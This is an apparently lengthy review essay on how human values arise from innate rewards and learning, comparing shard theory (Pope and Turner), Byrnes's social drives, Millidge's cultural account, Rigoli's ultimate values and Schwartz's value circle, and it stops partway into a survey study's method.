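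### What genes cannot specify

Turner thinks it is mostly impossible for evolution to have written human values into the genome. He compares evolution to an engineer who wants to build an AI system that values trees. She could try to write a program that looks inside the system, counts the trees it believes exist and rewards it accordingly. But before training, the system has no concept of a tree. It may have one after training, but she can't write the program in advance because she doesn't know which of the system's millions of numbers will represent that concept.

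The same difficulty applies to a genetically specified fear of death. A circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would have to detect that thought. But the concept of death forms in the cortex through learning, probably in a somewhat different place in each person, and genes can't specify a connection to a place that isn't predictable.

Sensory wiring is predictable, so genes could specify a circuit that receives signals from the eye, responds to anything shaped like a cute face and triggers a reward. They could do the same for sugar on the tongue. But Turner infers that they can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about cheating on a partner, seeking power or dealing with a person of higher status. Any strong feelings people have about these things must therefore have developed indirectly, from simple rewards and a great deal of learning.

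Turner uses the example of people born blind to answer a possible objection, that concepts form in predictable places. Early stages of vision occupy the same area in nearly everyone, so perhaps the concept of a person always forms at a certain distance from that area, where an innate circuit could detect it. But Turner says the brains of people born blind divide up their work very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others too. So either the circuit doesn't exist or people don't need it to care about each other.

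Turner is less confident of this than he was in 2022, when he put the chance that genes can reach several such mental events at about 8%. He lowered it to 3% after reading about newly hatched chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz considered their pecking innate, but another researcher, Kuo, had traced it to movements that chicks develop inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%, because a new training method called gradient routing can steer what an artificial network learns into a chosen region of the network. He doesn't know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex, but he now thinks they might.

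Critics have suggested a way for genes to influence concepts without having to locate them in the brain. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that responded to danger by changing the heartbeat and releasing stress hormones. The cortex receives signals about the state of the body and learns to predict them, as it does with its other inputs. Any concept that helps it predict a racing heart, such as a stranger with a knife, becomes linked to the old fear circuit. Thinking about the stranger can then set off some of the fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility and expects that it happens to some extent, but he asked for evidence that it gives genes any real access to abstract ideas.

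Under this mechanism, part of his conclusion would still hold, because people would still have to learn the concept of an armed stranger. But the old circuits would have much more influence over which concepts people come to care about than they would through a handful of rewards for sugar and cute faces. Behaviour geneticists also object that many values are partly heritable, which a later section examines.

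### Explanations and predictions

Pope and Turner test the theory on familiar puzzles about how people behave. One is the philosopher Peter Singer's observation that almost anyone would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few give the price of the clothes to save a child far away. On their account, people learn to help in situations where they can see and hear the person in need. A toddler who comforts a crying friend may get a hug, or praise from a parent. The shards formed by these rewards activate when the person sees a struggling child. A letter from a charity has little in common with the situations that formed the shards, so it is less likely to activate them.

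A second puzzle is that people's concern barely grows with the number of lives at stake. Economists once asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If concern grew in proportion to the number of birds, the last group should have offered a hundred times as much as the first. In terms of shards, the question brings to mind a picture of one bird covered in oil, and the picture is much the same in all three groups. Hardly anyone's past rewards depended on caring about animals in proportion to their number.

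The third is Stanley Milgram's series of experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied the situation and counted how many participants continued to the strongest shock.

| Situation | Share who gave the strongest shock |
|---|---|
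| Learner in another room, heard only when he pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two other "participants", also actors, refuse to go on | 10% |

Pope and Turner suggest that most people develop shards for obeying and cooperating, because parents and teachers rewarded them for it. An experimenter in a lab coat creates a similar situation, which activates these shards. Their influence weakens when he speaks only by telephone. Bringing the learner closer activates the shards for helping people in distress.

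Pope and Turner wrote all these explanations decades after the findings, and they acknowledge that they couldn't have calculated Milgram's 65% in advance. The direction of the changes fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any theory in which the situation affects behavior. Schwartz, for instance, could explain the same results as a conflict between conformity and benevolence in which the situation determines how relevant each value is. Pope and Turner's explanations also depend on childhood rewards that nobody recorded.

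Pope and Turner use an invented finding to show that shard theory does rule some things out. In their example, someone claims that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, which makes it easier to sell them things and ask them for favours. Few people have ever been rewarded for giving in to others among sunflowers, and genes are unlikely to encode a sunflower detector linked to timidity. Shard theory therefore predicts, before anyone runs an experiment, that the claim is false.

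This is a real prediction, but an easy one, since hardly anyone would believe the claim anyway. A harder test would use people with unusual histories, such as children whose families send money to relatives abroad and who see how pleased their parents are when the relatives call to thank them. If shard theory is right, these children should grow into adults who distinguish less between nearby and distant need than their neighbours do. A researcher would have to record the rewards first and measure the values later. Without that record, almost any set of values would fit the theory, because a suitable history could have produced it.

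### How small values might become general

A collection of learned habits should change slowly, but people sometimes change what they do very quickly. A man who has supported his local football club's youth fund since he was a boy may read an argument for utilitarianism and send the money to a malaria charity instead. Any shard for utilitarianism would be only a few days old and should have less influence than one reinforced for decades. Prisoners of a totalitarian state can also work out which values their guards want to see and display them convincingly, without ever having been rewarded for it.

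One way to explain this is through competition. Some shards respond only to what is in front of a person, while others influence plans in nearly every situation. In a simple model, each shard i has a strength s_i, and the person follows it with probability

P(i) = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j).

Suppose a woman has one shard for eating candy and another for staying healthy. Both have strength 0, so each prevails half the time. The health shard leads her to walk home by a route that avoids the candy store. She then eats less candy and gets fewer of the rewards that would strengthen the candy shard, while her healthy habits are still rewarded. If the health shard grows to strength 3 and the candy shard stays at 0, she will follow the candy shard only about 5% of the time. A shard that is active in many situations can come to dominate this way, and she will look to others like someone with a general preference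 for health.

A more ambitious proposal tries to reconcile shard theory with a single, stable utility function, and gives planning a larger role. As a child grows up, she proposes plans to herself, her shards bid for or against them, and she gradually learns to think of plans that most of her shards will support. Eventually she can do this even in situations that none of her shards formed in, but she has to interpret how her shards apply there. For example, someone who likes winning has to translate "win" into "checkmate the king" when she first plays chess.

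People can often interpret their own reactions and habits in more than one way. A man who freezes when he sees a spider can treat this as a reflex he would like to get rid of, or he can conclude that he dislikes spiders and avoid places that have them. A woman brought up never to lie can decide that lying is wrong in itself, or that honesty was a useful rule for making people happy and happiness is what she cares about. This kind of reflection turns particular habits into general principles, and arguments can influence the result.

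On this view, a person's underlying utility function looks something like

U(plan) = Σ w_i b_i(plan),

where b_i is how strongly shard i would bid for the plan once she has interpreted it, and w_i is that shard's weight. Her aim of satisfying her shards never changes, even if she loses her religion or finds one. The believer and the apostate are doing the same thing with different shards.

But the function is stable only because it is so general. Everyone aims to satisfy their own shards, so we can't use that aim to predict anything about a particular person without knowing their shards and the weights of those shards, which can change. Two women with the same shards could also end up with different utility functions because one treated her upbringing as a set of rules and the other treated hers as a set of means to happiness. If so, neither had a definite utility function before she began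 to reflect. Supporters of the coarse account usually want a function that exists before the person reflects and explains how they would do so.

The proposal also holds that people plan only some of the time. They act on habit for much of the day, and sometimes a strong shard overrides their plans, as when a parent risks everything for a child.

### Attention and deliberate control

Critics who approach shard theory from psychology and neuroscience see it mainly as a theory of conditioning, the kind of learning that made Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivate at the sound of a metronome after repeatedly hearing it with their food. They accept that conditioning ties behaviour to context, much as Pope and Turner describe, but object that the theory does little to explain how people deliberately override their conditioning.

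Research on attention illustrates the difference. One brain network picks out whatever is striking, such as a bright colour, a sudden noise or something that has brought a reward before. Another, which the neuroscientists Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman described in 2002, directs attention according to a person's current goals. In experiments by Anderson and colleagues, published in 2016, people searched for circles of particular colours and earned money for finding some of them. Afterwards, the colours that had earned money caught their attention faster, and the effect was larger in people whose brains released more dopamine. A shard theorist would expect this, but the same people can also decide to ignore a colour because the task has changed.

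Suppose a man opens the office fridge and sees a carton of juice. Past rewards draw his attention to it, and he starts to reach for it. Then he remembers that it belongs to a colleague who would be upset, and he gets water instead. We can explain this without assuming that he was ever rewarded for taking water from that fridge. He combined a fact about who owns the juice with a belief about how his colleague would feel, and people can do this in situations they have never met before.

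Shard theorists can reply that their theory already includes a model of the world and an ability to plan, and that the thought about the colleague could come from a shard that grew from earlier rewards for being considerate. That is plausible for this example, but if every deliberate thought is attributed to some shard, no evidence about deliberate control could count against the theory. To answer the objection fully, shard theorists would have to explain how planning directs attention and when it determines what a person does.

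Critics also point out that conditioning doesn't require a concept. A child may reach for a juice carton without ever having formed the idea that she likes juice. That is a problem for the claim that most shards attach to concepts in a person's model of the world. People also get many of the ideas behind their long-term plans by watching and listening to others, without being rewarded themselves.

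The same critics think conscious thought interrupts conditioned behaviour only now and then, and often fails to override it. If a plan to stay healthy reliably overrode the desire for candy, nobody would find it hard to stick to a diet. Their objection is therefore compatible with shards driving most everyday choices. It mainly weakens the idea that shards alone could explain the rarer choices people make on principle, including many of those they consider most important.

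They also raise a doubt about how much brain structure matters. Supporters of shard theory sometimes claim that experience shapes values far more than the learner's design does. Yet a dog and a child who grow up in the same house end up with very different values. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the dog also has a different nose and different innate rewards, so its experiences differ even in the same rooms. Separating the effects of structure and experience would require learners that differ in structure but get the same rewards.

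### Older ideas and a missing definition

Some critics think most of shard theory is true but hardly any of the true part is new. They trace it to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain works mainly by predicting its inputs, and to earlier models of the mind as a group of competing parts. In their view, the new ideas, such as the argument about genes, are somewhat confused. They also complain that the new vocabulary hides the older research from AI researchers and makes it harder for people in other fields to contribute.

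The idea of bidding has a precedent in research on the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Different regions of its brain specialise in different behaviours, such as tracking prey, fleeing or clinging to a rock. Each region sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour suits the situation. By default the lamprey's brain holds all these behaviours back. The striatum releases the one with the strongest signal, so the fish doesn't try to mate and flee at the same time.

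Whoever had the idea first, neuroscientists independently found something like bidding in the lamprey, which counts slightly in favour of Pope and Turner's theory. But the lamprey evidence supports only part of the theory. It shows how a brain can choose between competing behaviours, not that people learn those behaviours from reward, which is the more controversial claim.

A more serious weakness is that shard theory has no agreed mathematical definition of a shard, and no procedure for finding the shards in a given brain. The girl who likes juice might have one shard for juice, one for all sweet things, or separate ones for apple juice at home and orange juice at her grandmother's. The theory doesn't determine which. This makes it hard to say how many values a person has, even if the rest of the theory is correct.

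*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes a definition for artificial neural networks. When such a network learns from a reward, the training program slightly changes the numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. Each of these changes is a long list of small adjustments, Δθ. The proposal is to collect a great many of them and look for a set of recurring patterns d_1, d_2, d_3 and so on, such that each change is approximately the sum of just a few:

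Δθ ≈ Σ a_k d_k, with most of the a_k equal to zero.

Each pattern d_k would then count as a shard. On this definition, two rewards are similar if the changes they cause share a pattern. A single reward can contribute to several shards, which fits the original idea that an evening out with friends might strengthen both a liking for company and a liking for pizza.

The usual tool for finding such patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its inputs from as few components as possible. It would be difficult to use here because each change contains one number for every parameter of the network being studied. Storing enough changes would take a huge amount of memory, and the autoencoder itself could become too large to train. The changes also may not be sums of a few patterns at all. Encouragingly, Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning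 alters only a small share of a language model's parameters. The proposal includes no results and describes its choice of definitions as somewhat arbitrary.

This procedure would at least give the question "how many shards?" a numerical answer, although the answer would depend partly on how few patterns the researcher set the autoencoder to use. It cannot be used on people, because nobody can record the changes that each reward makes to the connections in a living brain.

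## A few innate drives, many learned desires, and the part played by culture

Shard theory explains how rewards could produce many values, but the rewards Pope and Turner describe are mostly simple ones, such as sugar and cute faces. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to identify the other innate rewards. He thinks people have dozens of innate drives, and that two kinds of social reward explain much of what adults care about, from kindness to status. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, accepts a similar picture of the brain but thinks people get most of the values they argue about from their culture. The psychologist Francesco Rigoli proposes that people infer a few general values from what has been rewarding in many different situations.

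### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

In *Two subsystems*, part of a series he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The parts that do, which he calls the learning subsystem, make up more than 90% of the brain's volume and include the cortex, the cerebellum, the amygdala and the striatum (which helps select actions). This subsystem starts out more or less random, so at first it produces nothing more useful than twitches.

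The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Evolution produced its circuits, which Byrnes compares to the part of a company's tax software that lists the forms each state requires. One rule gives an animal goosebumps when it is cold. Another makes an undernourished animal hungry, rewards it for finding food and slows its growth.

The steering subsystem's rewards guide what the learning subsystem learns. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in roughly the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while the person's rewards high status.

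Each subsystem also processes sensory input separately. A dark shape growing in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird, and a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run. Genes couldn't have attached this reaction to the visual cortex because, as Turner argued, they can't locate a learned concept there. Byrnes thinks genes can instead build crude detectors into the steering subsystem, which learning then connects to concepts.

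Byrnes holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. His division therefore differs from the discredited theory it resembles, in which a rational brain was added later to a primitive "lizard brain." It also doesn't separate noble motives from base ones, since in his account compassion depends on the steering subsystem just as hunger does.

Some evidence for the division comes from the brain's cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases of the mouse brain that classify neurons by which genes are active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a smaller set of types. By contrast, one neuroscientist had estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types.

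We would expect this if the cortex runs a general learning method, which can grow by adding copies, while the deep regions contain many special-purpose circuits that each need their own parts. Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. Stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has produced despair, shame and, in one case, extreme generosity.

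These findings make it more plausible that genes specify many separate drives, including some social ones, but they are much weaker evidence about values. Much of the variety in the brainstem may serve jobs like swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order. The atlases also can't show whether or how an adult's love of justice grew out of a drive. The review isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also endorses his division, but it is an essay that builds on his work and doesn't test it.

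### How drives produce desires

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and therefore came to seem good in itself. World peace and a nap can both be desires. This is close to the broad definition of a value, but Byrnes puts more emphasis on unlearning. The brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

An earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, illustrates this with a woman who has a little demon in her head. She makes plans according to her desires, and the demon edits the desires to match the rewards. If she gives a plan 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon makes whatever she was thinking about less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it edits by rules of thumb, and her desires end up somewhat inconsistent. For example, she wants to start her day early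 and also to keep her head on the pillow.

The essay also gives a reason, besides Turner's, why people don't simply come to want reward. Once a child has learned to expect a reward from candy, the error is 0, as it was for the mouse and its cheese. Years later she learns that candy causes a certain signal in her brain. The signal predicts the reward as well as candy does, but there is no error left to learn from, so she keeps wanting candy and doesn't come to want the signal.

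Some wants change without any learning. When a person considers eating a salty cracker, her brain predicts that it will supply salt, and her hypothalamus makes eating it more attractive if her body is short of salt. She might want the cracker after a run and ignore it after dinner. One drive and a change in her body explain both reactions, though an observer could describe them as two small values tied to two situations. So a want that depends on context isn't always evidence for a fine-grained account.

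### How a drive could respond to another person

The hypothalamus can detect salt through signals from the body. Social rewards are harder to explain. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you may feel a rush of pleasure, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of Xiu or of being cute.

Byrnes proposed a solution in a 2024 essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. His solution in the newest version, a May 2026 preprint with the same title, combines crude visual detectors, learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's control over attention.

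His simplest example, a fear of spiders, works much like the fear of an armed stranger in the previous section. A detector in the brainstem responds to skittering movement, and the amygdala or a neighbouring area learns which thoughts go with the fear, so a cobweb or a friend's warning can later trigger it. Byrnes adds that attention jumps to the spider. Otherwise, the person might learn to fear whatever they were thinking about when it appeared.

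Byrnes thinks the brainstem also detects faces, voices and other signs of people. When you notice Zoe, these detectors make your brain ignore the signals from your own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling your cortex represents in that time is one it associates with her. The steering subsystem can't identify Zoe, but it can detect stress or pleasure, so it can react to how she seems to feel.

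The reaction depends on whether she seems like a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. In simplified form,

reward = importance × friendliness × her apparent pleasure.

Friendliness is negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative for someone who seems to be suffering. Suppose your neighbour and your boss are both friends, each with a friendliness of 1 and an apparent pleasure of 2. If the importance is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss, their pleasure gives you rewards of 2 and 6. If the boss becomes an enemy with a friendliness of −1, her pleasure gives you a reward of −6.

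Byrnes divides these rewards into four groups, depending also on whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

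### Sympathy reward

Sympathy reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, even when the friend is far away and people only believe or imagine it. If the reward worked only in the friend's presence, people would soon learn that a friend's troubles stop hurting once the friend leaves the room, and their concern would fade. Byrnes proposes that learned predictions can trigger the reward signal itself, just as the warning about the spider triggers real fear. Each thought of the friend's trouble is then itself unpleasant, so the brain doesn't unlearn the concern.

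The most obvious thing people learn from sympathy reward is to help others. Byrnes thinks it also influences moral reasoning. When people consider various principles, some seem intuitively appealing, and he thinks one such as "we should work to prevent any sentient being from suffering" appeals largely because of sympathy reward. If so, what looks like the result of pure reasoning may have the same source as comforting a crying friend.

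It can also teach people to look away, since they feel better if they stop noticing the suffering. They may decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person, or actually fine. Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He thinks approval reward is part of the reason, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. Love may contribute too, and so may anxiety, which holds attention on whatever is wrong.

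Sympathy and approval can also conflict. If a harmless drug could cure sadness, sympathy would give people some motivation to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks most people wouldn't want to do this because approval reward discourages it and is usually stronger than sympathy. In his account, people's respect for the friend's wishes comes in large part from caring what others think of them.

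Adults often blame someone who gets involved with a problem and doesn't solve it more than they blame people who did nothing. Suppose Alice does some business with Bob, who is in serious trouble, and leaves him a little better off. Observers may condemn her for not doing more. Byrnes suggests that, from preschool onwards, people learn to tell friends from enemies by watching how others behave around someone who is suffering. On this account, Alice's businesslike manner counts against her, while someone who has never met Bob has given observers nothing to judge. They might have praised Alice if she had wept on television about lacking the resources to do more.

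### Approval reward

Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain why people want others to like them. When someone looks you in the eye, your brainstem detects it, and you become sensitive to their feelings just when they are thinking about you. If they are pleased at that moment, they are often pleased with you, so you learn to want them to like you.

The effect is strongest with people who seem important. Byrnes's nine-year-old son is always trying to make his parents laugh at his jokes, but he hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

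A person with this drive learns to value whatever the people she admires approve of. If they prize honesty, she will probably come to prize it too, and she could learn to prize baggy jeans in the same way. A single drive could therefore produce very different values in different families and countries. Byrnes uses this drive to explain much of both norm-following and the pursuit of prestige.

Most people don't feel that they are seeking approval, and Byrnes expects that the suggestion would offend them. The behaviour feels right to them. For example, he says social drives probably led him to think it was good to act with integrity, but he now has some motivation to do so even when he knows nobody would catch him if he didn't.

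He has also suggested why the values people profess are tidier than the ones they act on. Everyday desires come from hundreds of sources, including hunger, sex drive and laziness. People's desires about what to desire come disproportionately from one source, the drive for social status. Someone may like the idea of studying Swahili but dislike studying it, and so keep intending to start without doing so. If this is right, a person could have a short list of professed values and a long list of motives. The two brothers in the first section might have much the same reason for wanting to be non-smokers, although only one of them managed to quit.

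A reader commenting on *Social drives 2*, an essay on approval reward, objected that wanting approval can explain why people follow norms but not why they first began to enforce them. Punishing a liar earns you approval only if others already see it as a sign that you value honesty.

Byrnes answered with a two-stage story. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents can buy only one. Alice gets angry at Beth for making her evening worse. After many such quarrels, everyone has learned that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Carol, who admires Doris, can then show that she shares Doris's tastes by getting angry at Ella, who doesn't. Norm enforcement could start this way without a separate drive for it, although Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail how Alice's brain comes to treat Beth as an enemy.

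Byrnes says that he is less confident in the later parts of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and that the particular social circuits are the most speculative part. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. In one experiment, rats freed other rats from restraints only when they felt friendly towards them, but he notes that a simpler reward, such as one for hearing a happy squeak, might explain such behaviour. The theory has also changed quickly. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an older essay on the same subject, advising people not to bother reading it.

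### Values learned from a culture

Millidge thinks Byrnes looks for values in the wrong part of the brain. He thinks values such as justice are mainly concepts that people learn from others, and he expects to find them in the cortex's model of language and the social world. He calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

A child's cortex learns to predict what people will say and do, much as a language model learns to predict text. Adults often talk about right and wrong, so she forms a clear concept of fairness. At first this may be plain knowledge, like knowing that snow is white. It becomes a value when her brain connects it with reward, because her parents praise her for sharing and because she closely associates fairness with words such as "good", which she already likes.

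Once she has the concept of fairness, she can use it to plan. She can use her model of the world to work out what a fair person would do, even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her. Her cortex can also influence the reward signals that train it, much as people stop being afraid of a snake when they realise it is only a photograph. She can in effect reward herself for being fair, and fairness gradually becomes a habit.

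Millidge thinks innate rewards dominate behavior when people are hungry, cold or in danger. When their basic needs are met, these rewards become rare and leave many choices open, so people rely on cultural norms to decide what to do. His account predicts that social roles will strongly influence comfortable people but lose that influence when the roles start to threaten their basic needs.

He also thinks liking can spread from one concept to another. Suppose the cortex represents each concept c as a list of numbers, and estimates its value as a weighted sum,

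v(c) = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2.

Suppose a woman likes local farming and has no opinion about homeschooling. With weights of 1 and 0 on a concept's two coordinates, farming at (1, 0) has a value of 1, and homeschooling at (0, 1) has a value of 0. She then spends a year among people who praise the two together. The association moves her concept of homeschooling to (0.6, 0.8), and its value rises to 0.6, though she has no experience of homeschooling and has heard no argument for it. Millidge uses this mechanism to explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues go together, and why repetition is such effective propaganda.

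A person's concepts, her estimates of how good they are, and her habits of thought can conflict with one another. For example, someone who has left a church may still judge other people by its rules. Millidge concludes that people have no utility function and that philosophers won't find a coherent moral system behind human values. Byrnes sees no particular reason to expect such a system, but he thinks Millidge goes too far because no one has shown that there isn't one.

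Byrnes also doubts that language is so important, because people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and they sometimes have trouble putting their values into words. Millidge replies that by "linguistic" he mostly means abstract concepts, which language shapes and helps people share.

Their disagreement about reward is harder to settle by rewording. Byrnes thinks impressing one's friends is as much an innate reward as eating when hungry, so in his view people who are warm and well fed still get plenty of reward. Millidge accepts that gaining status is innately rewarding, but thinks learned ideas largely determine how people pursue status and also motivate people in their own right.

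Research on social norms fits parts of both accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes how children pick up many norms without being deliberately taught, and how people often become motivated both to obey the norms they adopt and to enforce them. Millidge would expect children to learn this way, but such learning doesn't explain where the motivation comes from. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that norms spread partly through approval and disapproval, which work as reward and punishment. If so, much of what Millidge attributes to culture may reach people through the drive that Byrnes describes.

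### Inferring one purpose from many situations

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes a more exact account of how innate rewards produce a general value. The account has three levels. Basic values, at the bottom, are experiences that are good or bad without any learning, such as food, pain and the esteem of others. Contextual values, in the middle, are things that lead to basic values in particular situations. An ultimate value, at the top, is a general rule or goal that a person follows in every situation.

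Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each would lead him to act differently on the battlefield, in the palace and in the agora (the public square). The numbers are the chances that each action will be rewarding.

| | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battlefield** | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| **Palace** | Rally the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
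| **Agora** | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |
| **Average** | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The brain then works backwards. It assumes that life will be rewarding and asks which ultimate value would best explain that. By Bayes' rule,

P(value | reward) = P(value) × R(value) / Σ P(v) × R(v),

where P(value) is how attractive the value seemed beforehand, R(value) is its average chance of reward, and the sum covers all three options. If the three start out equally attractive and Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place, conquest gets a probability of 0.5, and philosophy and luxury get 0.25 each. He chooses conquest. From then on he pursues it even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding, because what began as a means to reward has become an end. Rigoli thinks people evolved to do this because following one good rule everywhere is much easier than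 working out the best action in each situation.

Rigoli also suggests that people pursue their ultimate value more vigorously when they are less uncertain about it, and he measures that uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p. Using logarithms to base 2, entropy for three options runs from 0 to about 1.58. This Alexander scores 1.5, so the model predicts that he will pursue conquest rather weakly. Rigoli gives the probabilities as 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which lowers the entropy to 1.16. But to get those figures, Alexander must have found conquest more attractive to begin with or expected to spend more time in situations that reward it, so much of his predicted vigor comes from assumptions that the table doesn't explain.

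Culture could influence values through those assumptions. Rigoli thinks basic values are nearly the same everywhere, while ultimate values depend on a society's environment, technology and structure. Other people suggest purposes a person might adopt, and their admiration is itself a basic value. Rigoli doesn't model in detail how people learn any of this.

Rigoli's account is closest to the coarse view, since one general purpose guides a person in every situation. It still allows for temptation, because luxury can temporarily become the better choice if the sight of wine makes Alexander think of life as mostly palace life. With the numbers above, this happens once he gives the palace more than about 76% of the weight. Rigoli also mentions that people may pursue several ultimate values at once, each in proportion to its probability. That version would be much closer to a fine-grained account.

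### What keeps an adult value going

All three accounts combine innate reward with learning from other people, so they agree about many cases. They differ most on how much adult values depend on continuing reward. Suppose a woman who has always returned lost wallets moves to a city where nobody admires people for doing so, and she finds a wallet in an empty street.

Byrnes, Millidge and Rigoli would probably all expect her to return it that evening. Byrnes would expect her to keep doing so as long as it feels rewarding, perhaps because she can imagine her grandmother's approval. The habit should weaken if everyone she looks up to came to think it foolish. Millidge would expect it to last as long as she connects honesty with being a good person, and to change if she absorbed a different idea of goodness from books or conversation. Rigoli would expect her to be honest even when it doesn't benefit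 her, but he doesn't specify how often people reconsider an ultimate value.

People with unusual social drives could help to decide between the accounts. Byrnes has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and reports that they understood the world, themselves and language. He thinks they lacked some of the usual social instincts. If learning a culture's moral concepts were enough to make people care about them, these people should have cared as much as anyone else, which suggests that something besides concepts is necessary. Millidge can reply that his account also requires a connection between concepts and reward, and that this connection may have failed to form in them.

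Byrnes also expects people with generally weak arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to ignore a stranger at the edge of their vision but still react when someone looks them in the eye. They would then get more approval reward relative to sympathy reward, and care more about status relative to compassion. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so he expects the opposite pattern in them. He hasn't checked the prediction about people with weak arousal and doesn't consider it a strong one.

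Another difficulty is that Byrnes's theory can explain many combinations of traits after the fact. One reader reported wanting very much to be liked while feeling almost no guilt or concern for others. Byrnes suggested that the reader might have these feelings without noticing them, or might have learned to avoid sympathy because it was once so painful. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to measure people's reactions to faces and eye contact, then measure their values years later. They would also need to separate the effects of drives from those of upbringing, which twin studies can help them do.

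Daniel Sznycer led a 2018 study that compared pride across several countries. He calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts others will value, Estrada reports in a news story for the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). Some psychologists had thought that the Japanese don't promote themselves as people elsewhere do. But according to UCSB, the Japanese participants' pride closely tracked what people valued both in Japan and in all the other countries.

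This fits a shared drive for approval, though the study wasn't designed to test Byrnes's theory. It is less useful for judging how much culture contributes, because the countries seem to have largely agreed about which acts deserved admiration. Acts that one country admires and another despises would be more informative, especially among people who have moved between the two. If immigrants' values come to match the opinions of the people they now look up to, even while they still read and watch their old country's media, that would support Byrnes. If their values instead follow what they read and watch, regardless of whose approval they want, that would support Millidge.

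## How many values surveys can tell apart

Byrnes, Millidge and Rigoli disagree about where general values come from, but none of them has counted people's values. Psychologists have tried to do so by asking thousands of people what matters to them and looking at which answers go together. A few general values may describe a person fairly well if the answers to dozens of questions follow a simple pattern, but they leave something out if each answer adds information that the others don't.

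### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz expects people everywhere to recognise the same ten values, because he derives them from three needs he thinks everyone has to cope with: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the need for their groups to survive. He arranges the values in a circle, with those that are easy to pursue together side by side and those that conflict far apart. Defying a boss, for instance, suits both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity.

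| Broad value | Basic values it contains | Opposite side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Openness to change** | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) | Conservation |
| **Self-transcendence** | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) | Self-enhancement |
| **Conservation** | Security, conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition | Openness to change |
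| **Self-enhancement** | Achievement (success by society's standards), power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |

Hedonism also has something in common with self-enhancement, so some researchers put it between the two groups.

Schwartz has compared the circle to the colour spectrum, which people can divide into a few colours or many. In 1992 he called his division into ten values arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) replaced the ten with nineteen narrower values. It split universalism, for example, into tolerance, protection of nature, and concern for justice.

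The number of values depends on people's answers as well as the researcher's choices. Stimulation could have been split into three values (excitement, novelty and challenge), but people's answers gave no reason to separate them. Humility wasn't in the original definitions. It became its own value because answers to questions about modesty and contentment kept separating from answers to questions about tradition.

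### Testing the structure

Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen values with 6,059 people in ten countries, about two-thirds of them students. Participants read 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, and rated how similar each person was to themselves.

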